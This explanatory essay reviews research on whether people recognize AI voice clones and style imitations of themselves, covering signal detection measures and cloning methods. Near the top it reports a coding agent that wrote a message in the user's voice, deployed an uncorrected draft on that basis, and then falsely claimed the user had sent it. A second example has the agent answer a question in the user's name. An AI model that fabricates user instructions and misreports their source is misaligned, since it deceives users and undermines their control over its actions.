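# Can people recognize their own voice or writing when an AI imitates them?

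## What it means to recognize your own voice or words

Self-recognition is judging from sound or style that a recording or text is one's own. People do it when they hear themselves on an answering machine or come across an old letter they wrote. These judgments usually have few consequences, but they matter more now that AI systems can produce a voice clone (synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person from a sample of their speech) or a style imitation (text that a language model generates to read as if a particular person had written it). Psychologists have long studied parts of the problem, such as how people remember who said what. But few experiments present people with AI imitations of themselves, and none seems to cover the case where an AI agent asks its user to confirm a past instruction. Much of the evidence therefore comes from related settings.

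*The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes a coding agent that mistook its own words for the user's. In January 2026 the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code, which can run commands and publish files, for the five worst errors in a draft article. It found five typos. The agent then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the draft without correcting them. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

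Dwyer was in a good position to object because the exchange had just happened and the message went against what he had asked for. He might find it harder to tell whether he had said something if the agent brought up a message from three weeks ago, or played a clip in his voice, and the content was something he might well have wanted.

### Three ways to answer

A person could recognize their own voice or writing by how it sounds or reads, which is self-recognition in the strict sense. In *VoiceMorph*, Shimizu, Gao and colleagues (2025) played 21 people recordings of their own voice, along with synthetic versions blended to varying degrees with a stranger's, and then interviewed them. Several said they listened for intonation and for which words the speaker stressed.

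He could also try to remember the occasion. In an experiment on writing with a chatbot, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025, *The AI Memory Gap*) asked separately about two kinds of memory. Item memory is remembering that one has encountered something before, and source memory is remembering where it came from, for example oneself or an AI. Someone can be quite sure of having seen the sentence about deploying but not know whether they typed it or read it on the screen. When people remember few details, they tend to rely on how familiar a text feels and how easily it reads, so what feels like remembering may be closer to a judgement of style.

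Dwyer could also ask whether it is the sort of thing he would say. This test doesn't require a good ear or a good memory, and it works even on a paraphrase. It is also the easiest test to defeat, since an imitator only has to know what the person is likely to want. In another of Dwyer's examples, the agent asked whether it should rerun an incomplete search for flights. It then answered in his name with something plenty of people would say, that this was enough and he would check the missing routes by hand.

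A person who says "yes, that was me" may be relying on any mixture of these, and may not know which. Experiments can separate them. Shimizu and colleagues had each participant read two sentences from a standard passage, so that plausibility gave no clue, and then showed a video full of speech before the test so that nobody could compare the clips with a fresh memory of the recording session. Their results therefore concern recognition by sound, and are little guide to how well the same people would judge a message about their own work from last month.

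### How the imitations are made

Most current voice cloning starts from a short recording and needs no retraining for each new speaker. *Confucius4-TTS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. A speech model first turns the recording into a series of measurements, one set for each moment. A second network, the speaker encoder, condenses these into an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing the voice. Similar voices have embeddings that lie close together, and other systems use embeddings to represent writing style in the same way. The generator takes the embedding, followed by the text to be spoken, and predicts a sequence of small speech units, each from the ones before it, as a language model predicts words. Another module, using the original recording as a guide to the voice, turns the units into a spectrogram, a map of how much energy the sound has at each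 frequency over time. A last component converts the spectrogram into audible sound.

The embedding captures a voice rather than a sentence because of how the system was trained. For each training example, the developers took two different utterances by one speaker, gave the system the first as a reference and had it produce the second. The words of the first didn't help with this, so the system had to rely on whatever the two utterances had in common.

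AI can imitate a voice from very little speech. The system in the *VoiceMorph* experiment needed about ten seconds of speech to produce an embedding of 192 numbers. *Alania-2* (2026), a report on a Turkish speech system, gives similarity scores of 0.56 for clones from five seconds of reference audio and 0.64 to 0.67 for clones from 20 to 30 seconds. Longer reference audio made the clones worse, and with a full minute the speech became badly garbled.

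An embedding leaves out some information, however. In the default mode of Confucius4-TTS, the part of the system that plans the speech gets only the embedding and the text, so the rhythm and melody of the new sentence need not follow those of the reference. Other designs feed in the reference audio itself as a sequence of units, in some cases with its transcript, and the model continues as if the same person were still talking. That preserves more of how the person speaks. People may well recognize embedding-based clones of themselves by intonation and stress, the cues that Shimizu's participants named. Developers mostly measure likeness by comparing embeddings, so a clone can score well and still sound wrong to the person it copies. YourTTS, an older system described in *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025), can even use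 that comparison as a training target.

The easy way to imitate someone's writing is to put samples of it into the prompt. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an example prompt that contains five excerpts from an author, tells the model to pick up their vocabulary, syntax, cadence and tone without quoting them, and supplies a tweet to paraphrase. The experiments tried up to 20 excerpts, and five worked best. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) also used five, along with a summary of what the new text should cover, to imitate more than 400 ordinary writers. Models of the GPT-4o generation came fairly close to the writers' styles in news articles and emails but did worse with blogs and forum posts, where personal style is looser.

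Newer models did not clearly fix this. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models available in January 2026 one sample from each of 100 writers of product reviews. They counted an imitation as successful if the distance between its style embedding and the sample's was below a cut-off, chosen to best separate pairs of human texts by the same author from pairs by different authors. Most of the models struggled. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but a check for overlap showed that it had copied sentences and phrases from the samples. This complicates self-recognition, because a writer who read such a text would correctly recognize their own phrases in something they didn't write.

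Fine-tuning, the more resource-intensive method, means training the model further on the person's texts so that its internal parameters change. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), the experimenters paired excerpts by each of 30 living authors with descriptions of their content, and trained GPT-4o to turn each description back into the excerpt. This took on average 583 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as prompting did. There is some evidence that the extra training helps. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that expert readers' ratings of quality and of faithfulness to the author's style correlated at 0.64 for prompted texts and only 0.39 for fine-tuned ones. The suggested explanation is that prompted texts still had the clichés and purple prose of AI writing, which lowered both ratings. This evidence is rather indirect.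 It also concerns published authors, whose books supply far more text than most people have written, although an agent with access to years of someone's sent mail would also have plenty of material.

### Scoring recognition

Suppose a listener hears a series of clips, some real recordings of their voice and some clones, and answers "mine" or "not mine" to each. Answering "mine" to a clone is a false acceptance, and answering "not mine" to a real recording is a false rejection.

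Psychologists usually analyse such answers with signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. In this theory, every clip gives the listener some impression of hearing their own voice. Real clips give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, so the strongest ones from clones overlap with the weakest ones from real clips. The listener says "mine" whenever the impression passes a certain level, called the criterion. The answers therefore depend on sensitivity, which is how far apart the impressions from real clips and clones are, and on bias, which is how high the listener sets the criterion.

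Let H be the share of real clips the listener accepts and F the share of clones. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) is 0. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is 0 for someone who cannot tell real from cloned, and it rises as they get better at it. Bias, written c, is negative for someone who leans towards answering "mine" and positive for someone who leans towards "not mine".

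Take a person who says "mine" to 90% of real clips and to 40% of clones. The corresponding z values are 1.28 and −0.25, so d′ is 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.5. The bias c is about −0.5, a clear lean towards "mine". Here is that person next to three other imaginary listeners:

| Listener | Real clips accepted | Clones accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our example | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
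| Cautious | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Trusting | 99% | 80% | 1.48 | −1.58 |
| Guessing | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.25 |

The cautious listener accepts one clone in ten and the trusting listener accepts eight, yet they are about equally good at telling clones from real recordings. They differ in how readily they say yes. The cautious listener accepts few clones but, as a result of the same caution, also rejects 40% of the real recordings. The guesser accepts exactly as many clones as the person in our example but can't tell them from real recordings at all. A headline such as "people accepted 40% of clones" fits both. Without the share of real recordings accepted, we can learn almost nothing from it about whether anyone could hear the difference.

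(The separation of d′ from bias is clean only if the impressions follow normal curves of equal width. Plain yes-or-no answers cannot test that assumption, though ratings on a scale can.)

Real data show this pattern. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, asked 50 listeners to judge whether recordings of strangers' voices and clones of those voices were human or AI-generated. The listeners called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human, and the average d′ was 0.10, not reliably above zero. In a further experiment, the same clips were mixed with generic AI voices that sounded more artificial. Listeners then called 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices human. The average d′ barely changed, at 0.13, so the main difference was that listeners were more willing to say "human".

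### Three different questions

The listeners in that study were judging whether what they heard was synthetic. Whether the voice is the same person's and whether the listener said those words are separate questions that can have different answers, though the three are easily confused.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, asked separate groups the first two questions, using clones of 220 speakers. In one group, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices might be artificial. The median rate of "same" answers was 100% for two real clips of one speaker, 83% for a real clip and its clone, and 11% for clips of two similar-sounding people. In the other group, 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They were right about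 67% of the real clips and 61% of the clones, which works out to a d′ of roughly 0.7. The clones therefore preserved a speaker's identity quite well but still sounded a little artificial.

That figure is noticeably higher than the 0.10 that Lavan and colleagues found, although both teams used the same company's instant cloning service. Lavan's team supplied about four minutes of speech per clone, while Barrington's used each speaker's answers to two prompts. Lavan's team also removed breaths and hesitations from the human recordings. Either difference could explain the gap. Both studies used strangers' voices, so neither shows how well people do with their own.

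Someone who hears a voice clone and says "same person" is right in a sense, because the clone does have that person's voice. A user could likewise correctly say "yes, that's my voice" about a cloned clip, and an agent could then wrongly log the answer as "yes, I gave that instruction."

Whether a person said the words in a clip depends on what happened, and no property of the clip can settle it. A fully synthetic clip may contain words the person did say, if a program read out their typed message in their cloned voice. Someone may also have cut and rejoined a genuine recording to make a sentence the person never spoke. With text, a person may have approved a message that an AI drafted, and it is not obvious whether "I wrote that" is then true.

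Automatic tests separate at least the first two questions. Wang, Tripto and colleagues used one model to judge whether two texts had the same author and a separate detector to judge whether a text came from an AI. In studies with people, it is often less clear what a "yes" means. In *VoiceMorph*, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much each clip sounded like their own voice, which is a version of "is this the same person?" A high rating for a clone shows that the likeness was good, but not that the listener would have claimed to have spoken the words. When a person's voice could come only from that person, people could usually infer from the likeness that they had spoken the words, and they did so without noticing. Now that voices can be cloned, that inference needs separate evidence.

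## How well people recognize recordings of their own voice

Most people find even an unaltered recording of their own voice strange. They usually still recognize it as theirs, though less reliably than one might expect, given that they hear their own voice more than any other. Their accuracy with ordinary recordings is the baseline for judging how well they recognize AI clones of their voice.

### Why a recording sounds wrong

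When people speak, their voice reaches their inner ears through both the air and the bones of the skull. Microphones and other listeners pick up only the sound that travels through the air. The usual explanation is that bone carries low frequencies better than high ones, so people hear their own voice as deeper than it sounds to everyone else.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. *Perceived difficulty of upwind shouting is a misconception* cites measurements in which speakers heard most vowels mainly through the air path. The bone path dominated only for some vowels, and only between 1,000 and 2,000 Hz. In the experiment described in *Audio-Vocal Monitoring System Revealed by Mu-Rhythm Activity*, researchers tried to make recordings sound the way people hear themselves when speaking by turning the sound down below 1,000 Hz and up above it, the reverse of what the usual explanation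 suggests. Kimura and Yotsumoto (2018), in *Auditory traits of "own voice"*, had people compare several filtered versions of their recordings, including one they could adjust themselves. The version that seemed most like their own voice differed greatly from person to person, so probably no single correction makes recordings sound right for everyone.

### Adding the bone path back

Orepic, Kannape and colleagues (2023), in *Bone conduction facilitates self-other voice discrimination*, played recordings through the skull to supply the vibrations people normally hear when they speak. They recorded people saying "ah" and blended a steady half-second of it with the same sound from someone else, so that each blend contained between 15% and 85% of the participant's voice. Participants heard the blends either through the air or through a headset that sits on the cheekbones and vibrates the skull,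 then said whether each one sounded more like themselves or like the other person. The better someone can tell the two voices apart, the more steeply their "me" answers rise as the share of their own voice goes up.

In the first study, 16 people compared their own voice with a stranger's. The curve was steeper with bone conduction (p < 0.001), but only until the experimenters played them the unblended recording of their voice. After that they did better overall, and the headset no longer made a reliable difference. Presumably they could now listen for some feature of that recording, such as its pitch, without needing to know how they sound to themselves.

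The second study was a control, in which 16 other people heard an acquaintance's voice in place of their own. Bone conduction made no reliable difference to how well they told the acquaintance from a stranger, and a Bayesian analysis favoured "no effect" by about six to one. So the headset doesn't seem to work simply by giving clearer sound, or by helping with any voice that people know well.

The third study recruited 52 people in pairs of friends, so that each could supply a familiar voice for the other, and the main analysis used 43 of them. Bone conduction again helped people tell their own voice from a stranger's (p = 0.024) and from their friend's (p = 0.007), but it did not reliably help them tell their friend's voice from a stranger's (p = 0.26). The effects were modest. For own voice against stranger, the difference in slope was 0.10, compared with a slope of about 0.70. The estimate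 for friend against stranger was 0.05 in the same direction, so the effect of bone conduction differs less between one's own voice and other familiar voices than the p-values suggest.

It is also unclear why the headset helps. Orepic and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the vibration. They argue that if only the changed sound mattered, the headset should have made friends harder to recognize, since nobody is used to hearing a friend through their own skull. That doesn't quite follow, because a change that brings someone's own voice closer to the way they remember it could help them recognize that voice without making friends much harder to recognize. In the third study, the team also kept the volume so low that participants could not feel the vibrations. The controls are therefore evidence against a general benefit of the headset or of familiarity, but they don't show whether the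 sound or the touch is responsible.

### How often people get it right

At the end of the third study, participants heard unblended clips and said whether each was their own voice. They accepted 79% of their own clips, 17% of their friend's and 13% of a stranger's. Their d′ for telling their own voice from a stranger's was about 1.9, which is good but far from perfect. The main analysis left out the nine of 52 participants who accepted their own voice less than half the time.

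Most studies that test people on both their own voice and other people's report that they are less accurate with their own. In a typical experiment, first published in 2014 and described in full in Candini's *The contribution of visual and acoustic information to bodily self recognition* (2016), 62 Italian speakers heard pairs of short words or made-up words, each about two thirds of a second long. The voices belonged to the participant, to someone they met every day or to a stranger, and participants had to say whether either voice in the pair was their own. They were right about 75% of the pairs that included their voice and 90% of those that didn't. In *The lost ability to distinguish between self and other voice* (Candini, Avanzi and colleagues, 2018), 16 healthy older adults scored 72% and 88% on the same task. Candini also cites *Investigations of hemispheric specialization of self-voice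 recognition* (2008), where the figures were 86% for people's own voices and 95% for unfamiliar ones.

However, the gap between these percentages is not evidence that people find their own voice harder to identify than a friend's. When their own voice is absent, participants only have to answer "not me", without recognizing anybody. In the experiment with 62 people, the gap means that participants wrongly rejected their own voice more often (25%) than they wrongly accepted another voice as their own (10%). If we treat each pair as a single clip, d′ is about 2.0 and c is about 0.3, which indicates a bias towards answering "not mine".

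Xu, Homae and colleagues (2013), in *Acoustic cues for the recognition of self-voice and other-voice*, ran a fairer comparison. Their 30 participants came in groups of five colleagues, heard verbs lasting about 0.6 seconds and named the speaker, so recognizing themselves and recognizing a colleague were the same task. With the full range of frequencies, they named the right person about 82% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. There was no reliable difference between their own voice and their colleagues'. (The experimenters had shifted the pitch of most of these clips, so the rate for untouched recordings is probably higher.)

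Two other results suggest that people hear their own voice well. When Candini asked only whether the two voices in a pair belonged to the same person, participants scored 84% when the pair included their own voice and 85% when it didn't. In *Listen to yourself! Prioritization of self‐associated and own voice cues*, people judged whether a voice matched a label on the screen. They were more accurate with their own voice, even when the experimenters had assigned it to "friend" or "stranger". People seem to have trouble when they have to decide whether a voice is theirs.

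Candini attributes this lower accuracy with one's own voice to two things: recordings lack the sound that speakers normally hear through bone conduction, and many people dislike hearing themselves recorded. But she also describes an experiment by Hughes and Nicholson in which people were less accurate with their own faces too, which bone conduction can't explain. A general caution about saying "that's me" may explain part of the result.

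### Why some studies find almost perfect recognition

These figures seem to conflict with the *VoiceMorph* experiment, in which Shimizu and colleagues found that untouched recordings of people's own voices got an average rating of 6.74 out of 7. An even cleaner result comes from Zheng, MacDonald and colleagues (2011), in *Perceiving a Stranger's Voice as Being One's Own*. In a pilot test, ten people heard 20 pairs of clips, each pair containing the same word in their own voice and in a stranger's. All ten picked out their own voice every time. The conditions differed a great deal:

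| Experiment | Clips | Other voices | Recent exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orepic and colleagues | Half-second vowel | A friend and a stranger | Had just heard blends of the same recordings | 79% of own clips accepted |
| Candini | Pairs of 0.7-second words | A daily contact and a stranger | Had just compared the same voices | 75% correct when own voice was present |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.6-second verbs | Four colleagues | Recorded 1–2 weeks before; heard sample sentences just before the test | About 82% correct, own and others together |
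| Zheng and colleagues, pilot | Pairs of one-syllable words | One stranger | Had just heard the stranger throughout a speaking task | 100% correct |
| Shimizu and colleagues | Ten-second sentences | Strangers from a public dataset | Recorded in the same session | 6.74 out of 7 |

Clip length probably explains a good deal of the variation in how well people recognize their own voice. Ten seconds of speech contain rhythm, intonation and accent, while a steady vowel has almost none of these. Candini offers a little direct evidence that more varied speech helps. When both clips in a pair were their own, participants recognized themselves in 83% of pairs with two different words and 74% of pairs that repeated one word.

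Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the pilot participants made no errors with single syllables. Their task was easier because they knew one of the two clips was theirs and only had to choose, so a reluctance to say "mine" couldn't lower their scores. Shimizu's participants had a different advantage. About a hundred of their 131 clips were synthetic, so the quality of an unaltered recording may have made it stand out.

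Recent exposure to one's own recordings also helps, as the first bone-conduction study showed. But a lack of it cannot explain the low scores in the table, because those participants had also just listened to their own recordings. The choice of other voices seems to matter least, since people mistook a friend's voice for their own about as often as they did a stranger's.

None of these experiments varied length, other voices and how recent the recording was together, so this explanation comes from comparing studies that differ in many ways. Still, people who hear a whole sentence they recorded earlier the same day will very probably recognize their own voice. If an AI agent played back a one-word "yes" from two weeks ago, the short-clip experiments would be the better guide, and people might well reject a genuine recording.

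### A stranger's voice in time with one's own speech

While speaking, people can partly accept a voice as their own that they would reject in a recording. In the main experiment by Zheng and colleagues, women said "day" or "too" into a microphone 155 times. For the first 20 trials, they heard themselves through headphones. After that, whenever they spoke, a computer played another woman saying the same word. Her voice started within a hundredth of a second of theirs and stopped when they did, and faint noise masked the sound of their own voices travelling through their bones.

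The 62 women in the analysis tended to agree that the stranger's voice felt like "a modified version of my voice", but they rated "my voice" at or below neutral. For five trials the stranger then said "page" or "test" instead of the matching word, and agreement with the "modified version" statement dropped below neutral. In the group that heard the mismatch early, those ratings returned only to about neutral after 85 more trials with matching words. Other experimenters have done the opposite, keeping the speaker's own voice and changing the word.

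The illusion looks weaker in a newer test. In *Rubber voice illusion exposed neural correlates of voice perception and vocal adaptation*, Welp, Hildelbrandt and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who said "ah" and heard a stranger's "ah" in time with it. Nineteen agreed at least slightly that the voice was their own, and 30 that it was a modified version of their own. When people said "bi" but heard "ah", 13 still agreed with the first statement and 23 with the second, so matching the sounds increased agreement only a little. The stranger's voice was deliberately made higher than the participants' own, which may have made it harder to accept.

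Both teams also found that speakers shifted their pitch towards the stranger's. In the 2011 experiment, 39 of the 62 women did so when saying "day", and nine shifted away. In the newer experiment, average pitch rose from 185 to 200 Hz when the sounds matched and hardly changed when they didn't. Welp and colleagues think the speakers unconsciously adopted the other voice. The shift may instead be simple imitation, since Zheng's participants kept their changed pitch even after the mismatched words had broken the illusion.

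### What people compare a recording with

Self-recognition can be thought of as comparing a clip with a stored impression of how one sounds. Part of this impression seems to be the same kind of knowledge people have of any familiar voice. When Xu and colleagues shifted the pitch by four semitones, people got worse at recognizing both themselves and their colleagues. When everything below roughly 2,300 Hz was removed, people recognized their own voice better (60%) than their colleagues' voices (50%). Those high frequencies depend heavily on the shape of the cavity around a person's larynx, so people may know their own voice in unusual detail. This is tentative, because an overall test did not show that the own-voice advantage differed between the filtering conditions (p = 0.14).

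Another part comes from the act of speaking, which combines sound conducted through bone, the feeling of the mouth and throat moving, and the exact timing of the sound, all of which a recording lacks. People can make up for this by learning how they sound in recordings. Orepic and colleagues cite older work in which people who often heard recordings of themselves, such as radio announcers, recognized their voices better.

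The final judgement, "this is me", is the step most prone to error. People can reject their own voice or mistake someone else's for it. In a 2018 study by Candini and colleagues, patients with damage to the left half of the brain rejected their own voice in 44% of the pairs that contained it. Patients with damage to the right half claimed to hear their own voice in 53% of the pairs that did not contain it.

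Healthy people seem to recognize their own voice partly by a feeling of familiarity. Orepic and colleagues found that participants who often failed to recognize their own voice also tended to mistake their friend's voice for their own (a correlation of 0.67). The correlation with mistaking a stranger's voice for their own was weak and not reliable (0.20). Some participants could apparently tell that a voice was familiar without being sure whose it was. A good clone of someone's voice should also sound familiar to them, so people who rely on that feeling would have little reason to reject it.

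## Whether people can tell a clone of their own voice from a recording

People seem to hear a difference between recordings of their own voice and clones of it, at least with the clones that researchers tested in 2025. However, no experiment seems to have mixed the two and asked people which ones they had recorded. To estimate how often people would mistake a good clone of their voice for a recording, we have to combine the few direct tests with studies of other people's voices.

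### Rating one's own clone

The *VoiceMorph* experiment provides the most direct evidence. The 21 participants, whom Shimizu and colleagues recruited through a university, had an average age of 29. The consent form mentioned "manipulated" voices but not cloning. Software from the company Cartesia made a clone of each participant from their short recording. The team also cloned a stranger of the same gender and similar age, then blended the two clones by averaging their embeddings:

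C = (1 − α)A + αB

A is the embedding of the participant's clone, B is the stranger's, and α is the stranger's share of the blend, which rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The 0% blend is the participant's own clone, and the 100% blend is the stranger's.

Participants heard the blends in random order, mixed with about 16 plays each of their own recording and of the stranger's voice. They had five seconds to rate how much each clip sounded like their own voice, on a scale from 1 to 7.

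| Clip | Name in the paper | Average rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own recording | Original | 6.74 | 6.64–6.84 |
| Participant's own clone | Morphed 0 | 4.36 | 3.71–5.01 |
| Stranger's clone | Morphed 100 | 1.48 | 1.03–1.92 |
| Stranger's clone | Cloned | 1.63 | 1.52–1.74 |

The label "Cloned" is easy to misread. It refers to the stranger's voice, so the rating of 1.63 does not mean that people firmly rejected clones of themselves. (Shimizu and colleagues write that participants heard this clip once and "Morphed 100" repeatedly. The intervals suggest the reverse, since repeated ratings should give a narrower one.)

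On average, people rated their own clone well below their recording and well above a stranger's voice. This is good evidence that they could hear a difference, but it gives only a rough idea of how large the difference was. Each participant seems to have heard their own unblended clone only once, so the average of 4.36 probably rests on 21 ratings. If so, the width of the interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which means some participants probably found their clone quite convincing while others thought it hardly sounded like them.

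The comparison also unfairly favored the real recordings. The team estimated the audio quality of 103 different files per participant, which fits 101 blends, one recording of the participant and one clip of the stranger. Participants therefore probably heard the same recording of themselves about 16 times, and may have learned to recognize the clip as well as their voice. The synthetic clips were also about two seconds shorter. Several participants noticed the faster speech, and some thought the software had given them a British accent.

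In a much larger experiment with other people's voices, *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) had 1,290 listeners judge whether two clips came from the same person. The speakers were public figures, whom listeners usually failed to name, and the clones came from a newer version of Cartesia's software. Listeners answered "same" 91% of the time for two parts of one recording, 69% for two different recordings of a speaker, and 59% for a recording and a clone. Changing the recording, without any cloning, thus produced most of the drop from 91% to 59%. Shimizu's participants might also have given ratings below 6.74 if they had heard themselves recorded on another day in another room.

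This effect is probably smaller for one's own voice. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) report in *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* that people recognize voices they know personally even when the speaker sounds different from one occasion to the next.

Poor sound may also have lowered the ratings of participants' clones. Software that predicts how listeners would rate audio quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, gave participants' own clones (the 0% blends) about 2.1, lower than any blend with a large share of the stranger's voice. The 100% blends scored more than 3. Shimizu and colleagues argue that quality had little influence, because its correlation with the ratings was only −0.10. But quality rose as the participant's share of the blend fell, so if better sound raised the ratings, the loss of likeness would have hidden that effect. A fairer test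 would compare clones of the same person that differ in sound quality.

### What the 35% threshold means

The experiment's best-known result is that people stop recognizing their own voice once someone else's makes up 35.2% of the blend (95% interval 31.4% to 38.1%). At that point, a smooth curve through the ratings drops below 4, the middle of the scale.

The 35% threshold marks where ratings fell below the midpoint of 4 as a stranger's voice was blended into the clone. The clones started out near that midpoint. Ratings fell about 2.4 points from a real recording to a clone, but only about 0.4 from the clone to the 35% blend. (The second figure is approximate because the smoothed curve need not start at exactly 4.36.) The threshold therefore doesn't show that people accept a voice as theirs until a third of it belongs to a stranger. If participants had rated their clones half a point lower,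 the curve would have started below 4 and there would have been no threshold. A better clone would presumably have raised the threshold.

The percentage is also a setting in Cartesia's software and may not match how much the voice has changed. In the team's measurements, the blends moved away from the original slowly at first, then faster around the middle of the range, so a 35% blend may be less than 35% of the way to the stranger's voice. Shimizu and colleagues had expected a sharp drop in the ratings, which would have made the threshold more meaningful, but the decline was gradual.

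Shimizu and colleagues could calculate individual thresholds for only 17 of the 21 participants. The other four may have rated even their unblended clone below 4, or never crossed the midpoint for some other reason. Among the 17, thresholds rose by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age (p = 0.048), which the researchers take as a sign that older people are more vulnerable. I would not put much weight on this, because the interval for the age effect runs from almost zero to 1.2, and the model, which included age and gender, was not significant overall (p = 0.131).

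A higher threshold may reflect bias rather than poorer hearing, since someone who rates every clip slightly higher will cross the midpoint later. Barrington and colleagues tested 604 listeners aged 18 to 77 and found that age made no reliable difference to how they judged clones of strangers' voices.

The response times are equally inconclusive. Participants took an average of 1.24 seconds to rate their own clone and 0.85 seconds to rate their own recording, and Shimizu and colleagues attribute the difference to extra mental effort. But the interval for the clone ranged from 0.75 to 1.72 seconds, and no difference between any two kinds of clip was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

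### Noticing one's own voice without warning

Shimizu's participants knew they were supposed to listen for their own voices, but people may also hear a clone of their voice when they have no reason to expect one. In 2024, OpenAI reported that during testing, its GPT-4o model, which could hold spoken conversations, had on rare occasions unexpectedly replied in a voice resembling the user's.

In *Your Robot, My Voice*, Kuch, Heisler and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice when a robot speaks in a clone of their own voice. They asked 50 German speakers to read five sentences aloud, supposedly to "prepare the interaction". Each participant then talked to a robot head three times, following the same script about planning a meeting. The robot spoke once in a clone of the participant's voice, once in a voice designed to suit its appearance and once in a strongly contrasting voice, usually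 of the other gender.

Only five of the 50 participants recognized their own voice before anyone asked about it. At the end, the experimenters replayed the three voices and asked whether participants had recognized one as a clone of their own. Eight said yes, and seven picked the right one. Once everyone knew that one of the voices was their clone, 38 identified it. Six chose the voice designed for the robot, one chose the contrasting voice and five were unsure.

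This final choice was fairly easy because participants could usually rule out the contrasting voice by gender, which left two candidates. Of the 44 people who chose one of those two, 86% were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They might have done worse if the alternative had been a clone of someone who sounded like them.

Still, the gap between eight people and 38 is striking because the voices were the same throughout. Most participants could hear the resemblance but didn't notice it until they had a reason to listen for it. Hearing the voice from a robot during a conversation about something else probably made them even less likely to connect it with themselves.

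An AI agent that plays a clip and asks "Was this you?" gives its user such a reason. The question should help the user recognize a genuine recording, but it should also draw their attention to how much a clone sounds like them. This is an inference from a different situation, since Kuch's participants knew the robot was speaking and never had to tell a clone from a real recording of themselves.

The quality of the clones also matters. Kuch and colleagues used a system called XTTS-v2. In Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025), *Finding the Human Voice in AI*, listeners rated XTTS-v2 clones lower than human speech but rated clones from the company ElevenLabs about as highly as human speech. With a better system, people might notice their own voice more often but find it harder to tell that the speech was synthetic.

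### Whether knowing a voice helps

Rosi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, compared listeners who knew a voice with listeners who did not. They recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated recordings and clones of their own and their friend's voices for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance. Forty-seven strangers rated the same voices.

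The strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings. People who knew the voices rated the clones about the same as the recordings or lower on trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. They gave higher ratings to clones they thought sounded more like the real person, whether themselves or their friend. Knowing a voice evidently changes how people judge its clone, perhaps because they can hear what the software has lost or smoothed over.

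However, these ratings don't show whether anyone could identify the clones. A listener might find a clone less trustworthy without suspecting that it is synthetic, or know that it is and still find it attractive. Ratings of traits such as competence also can't be right or wrong, so they give no rates of false acceptance or false rejection.

In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) had 47 people mark any parts of a clip that sounded artificial and then rate the voice on qualities such as expressiveness and clarity. Participants rated real and synthetic speech differently, even though they detected fully synthetic speech at below-chance levels. The scoring makes their detection look worse than it was, because it divided each clip into windows of a fifth of a second. Someone who marked one suspicious moment in a fully synthetic clip got credit for that moment and was counted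 as having missed the rest.

Direct tests of whether knowing a voice helps people detect a clone of it have produced conflicting results. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which 28 Spanish listeners heard real and cloned clips of celebrities speaking in interviews. For the Spanish celebrities, listeners were right 76.7% of the time when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they didn't, a difference that was not reliable. The paper cites a 2021 survey of 200 people by Wenger and colleagues that found a much larger gap, with about 80% correct for familiar voices and 50% for unfamiliar ones.

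The difference may come from improvements in cloning, since people who know a speaker would easily notice a crude system's mistakes. It may also come from how each team defined a familiar voice. The Spanish experiment was small enough that it could have missed a moderate advantage, and knowing an actor's voice from television differs from knowing a friend's. López-Jareño and colleagues suggest testing people on clones of their own and their friends' voices.

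Roswandowitz, Kathiresan and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity*, controlled familiarity by training 25 people to recognize four men's voices. Participants then heard short phrases and judged whether each came from a particular man. They were right 87% of the time with natural voices and 69% with fakes. They could match the words in the fakes almost as well as in natural speech, so the drop wasn't simply due to trouble understanding them. With fakes, they wrongly rejected the correct speaker in about 29% of cases and wrongly accepted a different one in about 30%, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. The fakes came from an older method, and people would probably identify the speaker more accurately from current clones.

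People who know a voice can recognize it in a clone and still notice differences. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), participants commented on a character that spoke in a clone of a voice they knew. Many said it resembled the person but stressed how it differed from the real voice. The middling ratings that Shimizu's participants gave their own clones may reflect the same mixed impression.

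A slightly odd sound is a useful warning that a friend's voice has been cloned, but it is less useful with one's own voice, because most people think they sound odd even in genuine recordings. They could easily dismiss the oddness of a clone for the same reason. Knowing a voice may therefore help people less in spotting a clone of their own voice than a clone of a close friend's, although no experiment here compares the two directly.

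### What strangers' performance suggests

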